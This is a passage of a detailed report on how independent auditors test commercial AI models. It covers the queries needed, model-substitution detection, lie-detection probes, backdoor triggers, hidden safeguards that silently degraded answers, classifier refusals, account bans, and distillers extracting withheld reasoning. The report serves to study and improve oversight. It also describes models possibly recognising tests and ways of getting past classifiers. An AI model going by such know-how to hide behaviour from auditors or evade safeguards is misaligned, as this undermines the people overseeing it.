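
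Detection takes many more queries when the advertised model often produces tells too. Suppose it does so in 50% of its answers and the cheaper model in 60%. Diverting a tenth of the requests then raises the overall rate from 50% to 51%, and a single tell no longer proves that a request was diverted. The auditor has to distinguish this one-point rise from chance variation in the observed rate, which shrinks inversely with the square root of the number of queries. With a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of a miss, this takes about 27,000 queries. If the gateway diverts a twentieth of the requests, the rise is half a point and the auditor needs about 108,000. Halving the diverted share *ε* now quadruples the number of queries needed, which is on the order of 1/*ε*².

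Zhang and colleagues tested IRIS on 17 commercial and open models by mixing real answers from pairs of them. For the typical pair, IRIS's scores separated honest from mixed traffic after roughly 64, 32, 16 and 8 queries when 5%, 10%, 20% and 40% of requests were diverted. The test the researchers propose for actual use needs more queries. With 80 queries and 30% of requests diverted, it caught the substitution 85% of the time on average, with a false positive rate of 1.7%. That average covers only the 218 of 272 pairs that differed enough to test. The other 54 included closely related models, such as two from the same family, which might be the easiest substitutes for a gateway to pass off.

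IRIS needs a trustworthy source of the advertised model to compare against, and building this reference takes additional queries beyond those counted above. If a developer sells a closed model only through its own API, there may be no independent source. Detecting a difference from the reference also doesn't prove fraud. Among companies that all claimed to serve the same open model, IRIS could distinguish 14 of 15 pairs because the companies compressed the model or ran it with different software.

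### More queries or deeper access

An auditor who cannot get enough queries could ask to see more of the model instead, or vice versa. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured when one can replace the other. They simulated audits with a probe, a small neural network trained to carry out the audit. They varied the probe's size, its number of queries, and how much of the audited model it could see, and ran each combination 64 times.

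| Task | Models audited | Queries | What the probe could see | Probe parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the gap between two groups' average predictions | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 500–200,000 |
| Detect an answer that belongs to a different input | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | 500–100,000 |
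| Detect whether a language model's reply is a lie | Mistral 24B, Gemma 27B, Llama 70B, Qwen 72B | 100–3,000 per model | text, token probabilities, hidden layers at six depths | 1,200–30,000 |

A model's hidden layers are the intermediate stages of its calculation. In each task, the probe had access to only the output at first, then to one more level at a time, working back towards the input.

Extra queries improved estimates of the gap between groups much more than deeper access did. With a reasonably large probe, going from 4 to 100 queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, while deeper access reduced it by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see. But the result doesn't show that 100 queries are enough for a real audit. Fifty ordinary queries per group leave a margin of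 error of up to 20 points. The probe could do better because the researchers had trained it on 1,155 similar models whose true gaps they knew.

In the second task, the developer hides the model's real answer by returning its answer to another input. The researchers measured success by the chance that the probe rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With access to predictions alone, the score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the probe had. On average it rose by 0.08 with the raw score, 0.06 with the last hidden layer, almost nothing with the middle one and 0.05 with the first. Queries beyond the first 100 or so per model added little.

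The lie detection result was in between. The table gives the average score for the four language models with the largest probe, on the same scale.

| What the probe could see | 100 replies | 1,000 replies | 3,000 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Text and token probabilities | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Also the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| All six hidden layers | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

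One hidden layer and 100 replies gave a slightly better result than 3,000 replies with no hidden layers. Adding the other five layers improved the result very little. A probe 25 times as large raised the score by at most 0.035.

The results behind these averages differ between models. On Qwen, 3,000 replies with token probabilities scored 0.88, well below the 0.98 from 100 replies with one hidden layer. On Gemma, both scored 0.93. On Mistral, the 3,000 replies scored higher, at 0.88 compared with 0.85, so in that case more queries made up for the lack of access to a hidden layer. An auditor would not know in advance which of these results to expect from a new model.

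The high scores also depended on the kind of lie. The researchers trained the probes on replies in which a system prompt told the model to deceive the user about simple facts. They then tested the probes on other lies, such as denying knowledge of an answer when the user announced a harmful purpose. With all the layers and 3,000 replies, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. Training on more replies made the probes that used hidden layers slightly worse at recognising new kinds of lie, perhaps because they learned details specific to the first kind.

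### What queries cannot reach

Outputs alone are least adequate for finding failures that an auditor does not know how to look for. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) point out in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that there are far too many possible inputs to test, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. A backdoor, for example, is a hidden behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. If the trigger is a string of eight lower-case letters, there are about 209 billion possibilities. Trying them all at 13,000 requests per minute, the limit on Anthropic's Scale tier, would take about 30 years.

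Casper and colleagues also note that black-box access does not let an auditor test a model separately from its filters, so a model may look safe only until the provider changes a filter or the filter fails. A developer who knows the test questions can also correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues for two kinds of access beyond queries. White-box access includes the model's parameters and internal activity, and lets auditors search for failures more efficiently. They can also retrain the model briefly to check for dormant harmful abilities, which ordinary queries to the original model might never reveal. "Outside-the-box" access covers documents, training data and the developer's own test results, which can help auditors decide where to look.

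Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), treat black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. It gives evidence about how the particular system behaves in practice, works for any kind of model, and carries fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' view that black-box access can be insufficient. The two papers differ mainly in emphasis, and Cen and Alur leave open which audits need deeper access.

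The experiments by Goyal and colleagues, who include Cen, suggest that queries are enough to measure a known property of the outputs, provided the answers are genuine, but are a poor substitute for access to the model's internals when the auditor needs to know how the model arrived at an answer. The experiments went no further than the hidden layers and did not cover retraining, training data or internal documents, so the small gains from the deeper layers are no argument against the wider access that Casper and colleagues want.

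Simulations of this kind also make auditing easier than it is in practice. The researchers need to know the right answers to train and score the probe, whereas a real auditor is usually trying to find them. The classifiers in the first two tasks had only five inputs, and the lies came from an existing collection of labelled replies. But a better-designed audit might achieve more than these probes did with the same resources, so the scores are not an upper limit.

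None of these simulated audits involved a provider's safety classifiers. If a classifier blocks a fifth of an auditor's prompts, the auditor can still get 30,000 answers by sending 37,500 prompts, but the sample will lack answers to the blocked prompts. Those are probably the prompts most likely to make the model fail, so the remaining answers would make the model behind the classifier look safer than it is.

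## How the same controls hinder outside testing

A rate limit, a refusal or a suspension can stall an audit, and each affects the results differently. An auditor who reaches a rate limit can wait and try again. A refusal by the model itself belongs in the data as a result, but if a classifier blocks the request first, the auditor doesn't learn how the model would have responded.

| What happens | What sets it off | What it means for the audit |
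|---|---|---|
| Rate limit: the API returns an error | Too much traffic, whatever its content | A delay |
| Refusal by the model: it writes that it won't help | The model's training | A valid observation |
| Refusal by a classifier: no answer, or part of one | The content of the prompt or answer | A gap in the data |
| Fallback: another model answers | The content of the prompt | An observation of the wrong model |
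| Suspension: the account stops working | The account's record | The end of the audit, and of any other work on that account |

Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues complained in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) that when a closed system gave no answer, researchers often could not tell whether a filter had caught the prompt, the model had declined, or the user interface had cut the answer off. (Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave.) Anthropic's API now gives a reason when a classifier refuses a request, which removes part of the confusion.

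The evidence for these obstacles is uneven. Researchers have reported suspensions, missing outputs and answers from the wrong model, and some say they avoid certain work for fear of losing their accounts. Claims that query limits stop audits, or that hidden changes to a model's answers distort their results, are mostly inferences from published prices and safeguards.

### Audits that cost too much

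*Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) lists rate limiting among the measures that impede independent evaluation, as does an earlier summary by several of the same researchers for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Neither describes an audit that failed because of rate limits.

For short questions and answers, the obstacle is usually small. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. At those prices, the auditor's 30,000 queries would cost $510 ($60 for the prompts and $450 for the answers), just over the Start tier's monthly cap of $500.

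Long tasks that a model carries out on its own are far more expensive. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus* (2026) gives a cost of $17.32 per task for Fable 5 on a coding benchmark at its highest reasoning setting. The $500 cap would cover 28 such tasks. If the model passed all 28, the auditor could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails on fewer than about 10% of such tasks. Running 30,000 would cost about $520,000. The price is likely to limit this kind of audit long before the rate limit does.

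### Suspended accounts

Longpre and 22 colleagues compared the policies of seven AI companies in early 2024 and drew on their own experience of testing AI systems. They knew of four companies that had suspended accounts during public-interest research: OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, which sells an image generator, did so most often. They withheld the details of most cases to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot check how many there were or what the researchers had done.

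The paper describes the case of Reid Southen, an artist and one of its authors. Southen and the scientist Gary Marcus had published evidence of what they called a "visual plagiarism problem" in Midjourney's images. Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account used for the tests, without giving a warning or a reason. It gave no refunds, so the losses soon reached hundreds of dollars. It also banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open another account.

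In its terms at the time, Midjourney threatened to recover money from users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money by doing so. Someone testing whether the system copies protected images has to try to make it do so, so the test looks like a violation. Midjourney also had a commercial interest in the result, and the paper does not establish whether that interest or the apparent violation led to the suspensions. Meta's licence for Llama 2 had a comparable rule, which ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit.

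The next table shows part of the comparison. "No" means that Longpre and colleagues found no sign of the practice in what the company had published.

| Company and system, early 2024 | Access to more than the finished output | Explained how it enforced its policy | Gave users reasons | Offered appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-4 | Scores for the top five tokens | Yes | No | Yes |
| Google, Gemini | No | No | Partly | No |
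| Anthropic, Claude 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| Inflection, Inflection-1 | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| Meta, Llama 2 | Full parameters | No | No | No |
| Midjourney, version 6 | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Command | No | No | No | No |

The researchers acknowledged that their account of researchers' experiences came from informal discussions among themselves and colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this kind of work. It left out people who had decided against it, lacked access or feared being sued. They also wrote that many researchers were hesitant to test OpenAI's models, although OpenAI's enforcement was often lax. The paper was part of a campaign for legal and technical protections, and the researchers acknowledged that the effects of such protections on misuse needed more study. The paper shows that suspensions happened at four companies, but not how common they were.

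Some entries in the table are now out of date. OpenAI extended its legal protection to some research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. According to Klyman and colleagues, Anthropic later began paying for reports of certain jailbreaks, but as of February 2025 no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Anthropic now has an appeal form, which users must open while logged in to the banned account. According to the training organisation SANS, it has also accepted reports of Fable 5 jailbreaks since July 2026 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. OpenAI's procedure for GPT-5 gives researchers a warning and usually seven days to respond, which is more notice than Southen had. But Anthropic's usage policy still forbids jailbreaking without prior authorisation, so a well-intentioned researcher who lacks it can still lose an account.

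Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many of those bans it reverses. The 2026 figures come from its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026), and the 2025 figures from its previous half-yearly update.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 |

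The share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%. This is not the share of bans that were mistaken, because only 3.5% of banned users appealed in 2026, and those banned by mistake probably had more reason to appeal. Anthropic made about 42,000 mistaken bans in six months if only the successful appeals had merit, and 1.2 million if users who didn't appeal were wrongly banned as often as those who did. The true number is probably much closer to 42,000, since many of the accounts were presumably fraudulent ones whose owners opened another instead of appealing.

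Anthropic does not report bans or appeals for research accounts separately, so outsiders can't work out how often it suspends researchers by mistake, or whether researchers' appeals succeed more often than other people's.

### Outputs that the API withholds

API providers deliberately withhold some information that would make audits easier. Longpre and colleagues wrote that researchers often need the scores a model gives to possible tokens, access to the model before and after safety training, and a version that does not change during the study. Closed systems rarely provide all of this. OpenAI and Google restricted the use of token probabilities in 2024 to prevent the theft of a model's final layer, and Anthropic returns only a summary of its models' reasoning.

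Without token probabilities, an auditor may need far more queries. In the "Yes" example, each question takes 900 queries instead of one, so an auditor with 300 such questions would need 270,000 queries instead of 300. Losing the probabilities does less harm in other tasks, such as the lie detection that Goyal and colleagues tested.

When an API returns only a summary of a model's reasoning, an auditor can't recover the missing parts by sending more queries. Suppose a model behaves well in a test, and the auditor wants to know whether it did so because it recognised the test. The full reasoning might show this. If the summary doesn't mention it, the auditor can't tell whether the model never considered the possibility or the summary left it out. How often summaries omit such remarks is unknown, since finding out would require the full text.

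A model's full reasoning is also valuable to distillers such as Moonshot, which tried to reconstruct it. An API that returned this reasoning to every paying customer would help both auditors and distillers.

### Answers from another model

The best-documented measurement problem arose in June 2026, when outside organisations tried to test Fable 5. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and the development of AI models. Through the API, a flagged prompt produced a refusal unless the tester had asked for a retry on the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, Opus 4.8 took over automatically. The tool recorded the switch in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to see which model they had tested.

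*Claude's Benchmark Problems* (DeepLearning.AI, 2026) collects testers' experiences. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, found that Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered in place of Fable 5 on about 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions. It counted those answers towards Fable 5's score. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the classifiers intervened on about 35% of tasks. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone, compared with 17.6% of those where Opus 4.8 took part. The two groups contained different tasks, so the use of Opus 4.8 may not explain the whole gap.

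Vals AI, another testing company, published two sets of scores for Fable 5, one that included answers from Opus 4.8 and one that counted refusals as failures. The overall index hardly differed, at 75.14% and 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, and Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The difference suggests that Opus 4.8 supplied about two-fifths of the correct answers counted in the higher score.

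Anthropic had said at the launch that its classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That average covers all customers, most of whom don't ask about viruses or software exploits. Vals AI's biology and cybersecurity questions were refused almost every time. Auditors who study dangerous capabilities work mainly in these subjects, so the published average is a poor guide to how often the classifiers will intervene in their sessions.

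Vals AI's score with fallback describes what a customer gets, while its score without fallback shows how much of Fable 5's own ability a customer can reach. Neither shows what the model could do for somebody who found a way past the classifiers, which an auditor would want to know to judge how much depends on them. Results also go out of date when Anthropic adjusts the classifiers, even if the model stays the same. Anthropic has since released Claude Opus 5, which according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus* addresses complaints about refusals of harmless science questions.

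The ARC Prize Foundation did not test Fable 5 at all, because Anthropic required all of the model's traffic to be stored for 30 days. The foundation runs a test of abstract reasoning and keeps some of its questions secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. It declined to hand over those questions under the storage rule.

### Hidden changes to the answers

With fallback, a tester can find out that another model has answered. Fable 5 originally had a further safeguard that gave no such sign. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively, if a request concerned the development of advanced language models, such as building the systems used to train them. Anthropic planned to weaken these answers by modifying the prompt, steering the model's internal activity, or adding a small amount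 of training.

In the press article *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported that Fable 5 would silently switch to a less capable model, but according to the quoted passage, it would not. The distinction matters to an auditor because a method that recognises models by their style might detect a different model but miss a weakened version of the right one.

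Anthropic changed course the day after the launch, promising that flagged requests would visibly go to Opus 4.8 and that the API would return a reason for each refusal. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), an earlier version of the card described the original safeguard.

Suppose an auditor had used Fable 5 in those first days to measure how well it could help automate AI research, and the full model could solve 60% of the test tasks. If the hidden safeguard had affected half the tasks and halved the success rate on them, the auditor would have measured 45%. The data would have looked complete and the model less capable than it was, whereas refusals would have shown the auditor that half the answers were missing.

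This safeguard and changes aimed at particular accounts are both documented, but there seems to be no published audit that either is known to have distorted. Researchers have proposed adding noise to the scores sent to suspected copiers, and Anthropic says it is developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for distillation. If a provider applied such measures to accounts its detectors flag, an auditor and an ordinary customer could send the same prompt and get answers of different quality. To notice this, the auditor would have to compare results with an unflagged account, but Anthropic's rules forbid using several accounts to avoid detection.

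### The companies' reasons

Anthropic's main argument for its filters is that the same request can come from a security professional or a criminal. In its launch announcement, it said it had made the classifiers cautious so that it could release Fable 5 sooner, and admitted that they would catch some harmless requests. For biology and chemistry, it sent most requests to Opus 4.8 instead of trying to separate legitimate requests from malicious ones. It also said that storing traffic would help it find and reduce false positives, as well as catch attacks.

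In a statement reproduced by Willison, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, which therefore has to be robust, and that takes time. It said an invisible one could be narrower and cause very few false positives. Anthropic then called the decision to hide the safeguard "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The argument makes sense against attackers, who learn from every visible refusal, but auditors need those refusals too, because they have no other way to check the claim that false positives are rare.

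Some of the reasons for these restrictions are commercial or political. Anthropic told Quiroz-Gutierrez that its terms forbid using Claude to build competing AI systems, which it described as standard in the industry, and that it did not want Claude to help foreign adversaries improve their chips. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, objected that if the aim was to slow AI's self-improvement, the company with the best model should stop using it for AI development and let everyone else have it. Klyman and colleagues suspect that companies are simply afraid of having flaws in their products exposed. They offer no direct evidence, and the companies' stated reasons would lead to much the same restrictions.

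### Work that researchers avoid

Restrictions can also deter research before it begins. The researchers in Longpre and colleagues' discussions relied on their accounts for other projects, so a suspension over one test could disrupt those too. Many waited for someone else to go first and then kept to the same limits. They had an incentive to study milder problems, such as text instead of disturbing images. Some shared their findings only with close contacts because they did not know what they could safely publish.

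These are self-reports, and nobody knows how much research was lost. The way the group gathered them could bias the picture in either direction, because it missed people who had given up entirely but relied on researchers frustrated enough to join a campaign.

Reporting from July 2026 describes a similar effect among security researchers, though mainly from refusals rather than suspensions. In Begeek's *À force de verrouiller leurs IA* (2026), Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, says that models from OpenAI and Anthropic give inconsistent answers and that their limits change almost daily, even in programmes that offer vetted users fewer restrictions. The same request might get a full answer, a shortened one or a refusal on different days, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026).

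Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security company NCC Group, says the refusals matter for defence because defenders have to try to exploit a suspected flaw to find out whether it is reachable and harmful. A defender trying to confirm a flaw therefore makes the same request as an attacker trying to use it. An unnamed researcher at a smartphone component maker said that, outside Anthropic's programme, the tools became almost useless once they detected security work.

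Some of these researchers have moved to open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Thompson mentions GLM, a Chinese model family that researchers can use without a provider's approval. Confidentiality is another reason to move, and better filters would not remove it. Paolo Stagno, the technical director of Crowdfense, uses the leading commercial models to work out how software functions, but searches for vulnerabilities only on local models so that an undisclosed flaw doesn't leak.

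The reports rely on a handful of people, so they don't show how many researchers have switched. Most of those quoted use AI to test other software and can often use another model, whereas an auditor of Claude has to test Claude. Auditors can still choose to study a different model, and Longpre and colleagues saw signs of this in 2024. Much of the research they knew of concerned Meta's Llama models, partly because researchers could run them on their own computers without risking an account. The models that are easiest to test may therefore receive more scrutiny than the most widely used or most capable ones.

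Joshua Saxe, a security researcher, wants companies to make their models' security capabilities widely available and deal with misuse through monitoring, abuse detection and rapid response. Saxe (2026) argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* that attackers are unlikely to depend on closed models, where dedicated teams can watch and block them. Anthropic moved partly in this direction in October, when it offered fewer filters to more security professionals in return for closer monitoring, according to LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026). This would help Thompson and Anley, whose requests trigger filters. It would do less for the auditor with 30,000 reworded questions, because the monitoring system could still flag that traffic as an attack.

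## Telling auditors from attackers

A provider arguably cannot tell auditors from attackers by their traffic alone. Both may send thousands of similar prompts, or prompts that the rules forbid. The detector's inputs include those prompts, the answers and some account data, but not what the customer means to do with the answers. A threshold strict enough to catch most attackers will therefore catch some auditors too.

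How many auditors it catches depends on how much the two kinds of traffic overlap. For every possible pattern of traffic, take the share of auditors who produce it and the share of attackers who do, and keep the smaller number. The sum of these numbers is the overlap, and every detector that looks only at traffic obeys the limit

share of attackers flagged − share of auditors flagged ≤ 1 − overlap

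Detection has a limit because a detector that flags a pattern flags everyone who produces it. If attackers' and auditors' traffic overlaps by 40%, a provider that catches 90% of attackers has to flag at least 30% of auditors, however good its software is. With no overlap, it could catch every attacker without flagging any auditors. No provider seems to have published a figure for real traffic, so estimates of the overlap have to rely on descriptions of what each group sends.

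### How similar the traffic is

Anthropic says the signs of a distillation attack are huge volume in a few areas, very repetitive prompts, and content especially useful for training a model. An auditor who sends 30,000 reworded questions shows the first two signs but usually not the third. The laboratories that Anthropic accused were trying to copy its models' abilities in coding, reasoning and tool use. An auditor is often looking for failures, such as dangerous advice or unequal treatment of two groups. Thousands of refusals with an occasional bad answer would make poor training data for a rival's programming assistant.

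This difference disappears when the auditor is measuring a skill. Someone testing how well a model writes code sends the same prompts a distiller would send. DeepSeek's politically sensitive questions would also fit an audit of political bias, and its requests to grade answers against set criteria resemble those many evaluators send when they use a model as a judge. MiniMax switched quickly to a new Claude model, and an auditor has good reason to do the same, because results for the old model no longer describe the current one.

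*China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies...*, a September 2026 advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, describes systems that distillers use to test whether a provider has degraded its answers as a defence. An auditor who suspects hidden changes to a model would run much the same test.

Requests for a model's hidden reasoning are a stronger sign of distillation, though auditors make them too, because they need that reasoning to check whether a model recognised a test. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes operators who, from the first week of July 2026, manipulated their exchanges with OpenAI's models to get at reasoning that the company withholds. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 explains why distillers want this reasoning in *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026). OpenAI trained some copies of a student model on a teacher's full reasoning and others on only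 the summaries and final answers that users see. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally scored higher on cybersecurity tests.

Auditors' and attackers' queries probably overlap even more when the attacker wants harmful answers, because the auditor is looking for the same failures. Their queries might differ after one succeeds, since an attacker would probably ask for more detail and an auditor would move on to the next wording. But a detector that relies on this difference can act only after the first harmful answer has got through.

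### What account data can show

The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that account data is uninformative. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing helped Anthropic expose DeepSeek's accounts, and an auditor who works from a single account shows no such coordination. OpenAI also looks for connected accounts. According to 新智元, it has been banning thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of accounts a week, and removes whole networks together. This approach could still mistake researchers in a university department for attackers, because they may share internet addresses, a payment card and prompt templates.

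Account data mostly shows who is behind the traffic, so the provider has to guess its purpose. Outsiders often cannot check the provider's conclusions. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) notes that OpenAI linked parts of the July campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

A provider can also reduce the overlap by describing harmless use more precisely. Anthropic spent several weeks rewriting the rules behind Fable 5's very broad biology classifier to exempt benign uses, and asked experts for feedback. This makes a threshold fairer to students and doctors, but it does less for an auditor who deliberately asks for dangerous biology, because the classifier should recognise that content.

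### Three hard cases

A safety team at a rival laboratory might test Claude in good faith and publish the results. Its requests could come from the same network and company card as those of colleagues who build models, so the kind of evidence Anthropic used to identify DeepSeek's researchers would also point to this team. Verifying the team's identity would deepen the suspicion. Even if everyone on the team is honest, their employer would hold 30,000 answers that another department could later train on. The team would need to agree in advance who may read the answers and when it will delete them. Anthropic's usage policy allows such an agreement through prior authorisation.

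When a customer is a firm that sells evaluations, the provider knows its identity but has to worry about what the firm sells. The firm may run thousands of difficult programming tasks on every leading model, and a developer might buy the graded answers as training data. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* addresses a related problem by requiring separate approval before a security firm uses the programme for its clients. In the arrangement Anthropic calls a managed service, clients receive finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and never see the model's raw output. A provider could let evaluation firms sell scores and reports on the same condition. Readers who wanted to check the scores would then lack the transcripts, which is a serious drawback in research that others are supposed to repeat.

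An academic who trains a small model on a large one's answers is doing what a distiller does. The academic may want to study how well copying works, or to build a tool that poses no competitive threat. IRIS, the audit that looks for substitute models, trains a classifier on answers from known models. Read literally, a ban on training with outputs would cover that classifier, even though it cannot generate text. These projects differ from commercial copying in the size of the student model and its intended use, neither of which is visible in the traffic.

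Universities are also under suspicion. In February 2026 OpenAI sent American lawmakers a memo warning about distillation. The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026) reports that OpenAI described both Chinese model providers and university research labs as using its models in ways that would greatly help to create competing ones. OpenAI had already taken the simplest approach in its 2024 early access terms, which ban any use of outputs to train a model, whatever the size or purpose.

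### Identity, purpose and later conduct

When query traffic doesn't show whether a customer is an auditor or an attacker, a provider can ask who the customer is and what they plan to do, then monitor whether they do it.

A verified identity gives the provider somebody to hold responsible and makes it harder to return after a ban. It is good evidence that an account belongs to an auditor only while attackers find it hard to obtain. Suppose a detector has flagged 100 accounts, 20 belonging to auditors and 80 to distillers. If 75% of the auditors have passed an identity check but only 5% of the distillers have, the verified accounts belong to 15 auditors and four distillers, and the provider can reasonably treat them leniently. But if this leniency attracts fraud until half of the distillers are verified, the group will contain 15 auditors and 40 distillers, and the check will no longer be much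 use.

An auditor could declare the account, the dates, the number of queries, the subjects, and the planned use of the answers, so that the provider can compare the declaration with the traffic. A distiller could easily file an identical declaration, so the company needs to verify who filed it and have someone read it. Declaring a test also gives the company advance notice, which adds to the risk Casper and colleagues warned of, that a developer will correct the answers without fixing the underlying fault.

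An auditor could get around part of this problem by giving the provider only a hash of the prompts before the test and the prompts themselves afterwards. Because changing a single prompt would change the hash, this would prove that the auditor had planned the test beforehand. It would not prove why the auditor ran the test, and the provider could not use it to judge a query during the test.

How users behave once they have access is the hardest signal to fake, but some of the evidence comes late. If someone who declared a study of dangerous advice asks for 10,000 solutions to programming problems, the provider can see the mismatch at once. Other signs, such as a published audit or a rival model that reproduces the original's habits, may take months to appear, long after a distiller has finished. Conduct is therefore more useful for deciding whose access to renew than for stopping a first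 attempt.

### Research credits

OpenAI and Anthropic already collect much of this information from researchers. They use it mainly to decide who gets free credits or fewer refusals.

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program supports people affiliated with an academic or other research organisation, and nonprofits that do research. Applicants must be in a country where OpenAI sells its API. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, staff assess whether the proposal is relevant and confirm that the applicant and institution are genuine. A grant is worth up to $1,000 and lasts 12 months. At one cent per query, the full amount pays for 100,000 queries, enough to search three times for a failure that occurs once in 10,000 queries, but only about a tenth of the number needed to measure its rate to within a fifth.

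The grant does not raise the account's rate limit, so a researcher who needs a higher one has to request it separately. OpenAI reviews applications four times a year and normally delivers the credits four to six weeks after each review. Someone who applies just after one review could wait about four months. Researchers who change universities have to apply again, because the credits stay with the old affiliation.

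OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program application* invites work that could get an account banned. It lists misuse and approaches to red teaming among its areas of interest, but applicants must still follow the usage policies. Researchers who think OpenAI has suspended them in error can appeal through its help centre.

Anthropic's External Researcher Access Program, meant for the auditors who probably need it most, offers free API credits for research on AI safety and alignment, but not access to unreleased models. In an early version, Anthropic asked applicants for their institution and role, a short research plan, links to earlier work, and any LinkedIn, GitHub and Google Scholar profiles. Anthropic now reviews applications once a month, and its *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* says it receives thousands each month.

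AI for Science, a separate Anthropic programme, began with a focus on biology and has since opened to other fields. It first offered up to $20,000 in credits for six months. Anthropic later raised this to $50,000 per project and said any researcher could apply. At one cent per query, $50,000 would pay for 5 million queries, more than any audit costed earlier would need. Projects go through a biosecurity assessment, and Anthropic's rules make its award decisions final.

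On its support page for the programme, Anthropic addresses researchers who want to avoid having their accounts flagged for deliberate red teaming or jailbreaking. It says that such work plays a crucial role in AI safety, but that "participants are not exempt from our Usage Policy." Its enforcement team acts on these accounts, as on any others, when the rate of violations reaches a threshold. Anthropic appears to apply the same rule in the External Researcher Access Program.

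By the time Anthropic awards credits, it knows who the researchers are and what they plan to do, but it still applies standard enforcement to them. The reason it gives is that it has to keep a large free programme sustainable, which suggests that the effort of supervising exceptions matters more than distrust of the applicants.

A threshold based on the rate of violations is also more likely to flag specialist red-teamers than general users. A company whose staff send 300 forbidden prompts among 30,000 ordinary ones has a rate of about 1%, while a red-teaming account that sends only the 300 has a rate of 100%. The red-teamers could lower their rate by adding harmless prompts, much as the proxy networks did, but they would then look more like someone trying to avoid detection.

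### Verified access for security and biology

A verified access tier goes further than credits because the provider relaxes some of its safeguards for users it has checked. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) justifies such a tier by pointing to the same ambiguity as the traffic argument. A request to find vulnerabilities in "my code" may come from a defender or an attacker, so OpenAI bases its decision partly on who is asking.

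By August 2026 OpenAI offered cybersecurity defenders two levels of access, described in Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Daybreak Blue provides the GPT-5.6 Sol model without its system-level cyber filters, and Daybreak Red provides a specialised model for confirming that flaws are exploitable and for more advanced research.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has three tiers. Individuals, including independent researchers, can apply only for the lowest, Defense Access, which covers work such as analysing malware and confirming vulnerabilities. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access is for organisations whose staff attack systems with permission, and allows up to 75 users. Applicants must attest to background checks and secure devices, and supply evidence such as professional certificates or a past test report. Specialized Access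 allows up to 25 users and covers tests of systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier with the US government.

OpenAI gives trusted access for biology research only to organisations whose research purpose fits their institution's mission. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* limits customers to the uses described in their approved application, which can include biosecurity work, and requires them to pay OpenAI's third-party costs if somebody breaks the terms with their credentials. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards cause a lot of friction for some legitimate researchers, and has also described a less restricted service for selected institutions with service agreements.

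Anthropic is setting up a counterpart with the US government for its strongest class of models, Mythos, and has enrolled the first participants. Other biologists and chemists have to use its Opus models, because Fable blocks professional biology questions. Anthropic's usage policy mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program with adjusted safeguards and its own eligibility rules.

The table compares the main programmes. People with research credits use ordinary API accounts, so the ordinary logging rules presumably apply to them.

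| Programme | Who can join | Credits | Logging and review | Usage policy | If access is refused or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Researcher Access | Affiliated researchers, research nonprofits | Up to $1,000 | Ordinary API rules | Applies | Appeal through the help centre |
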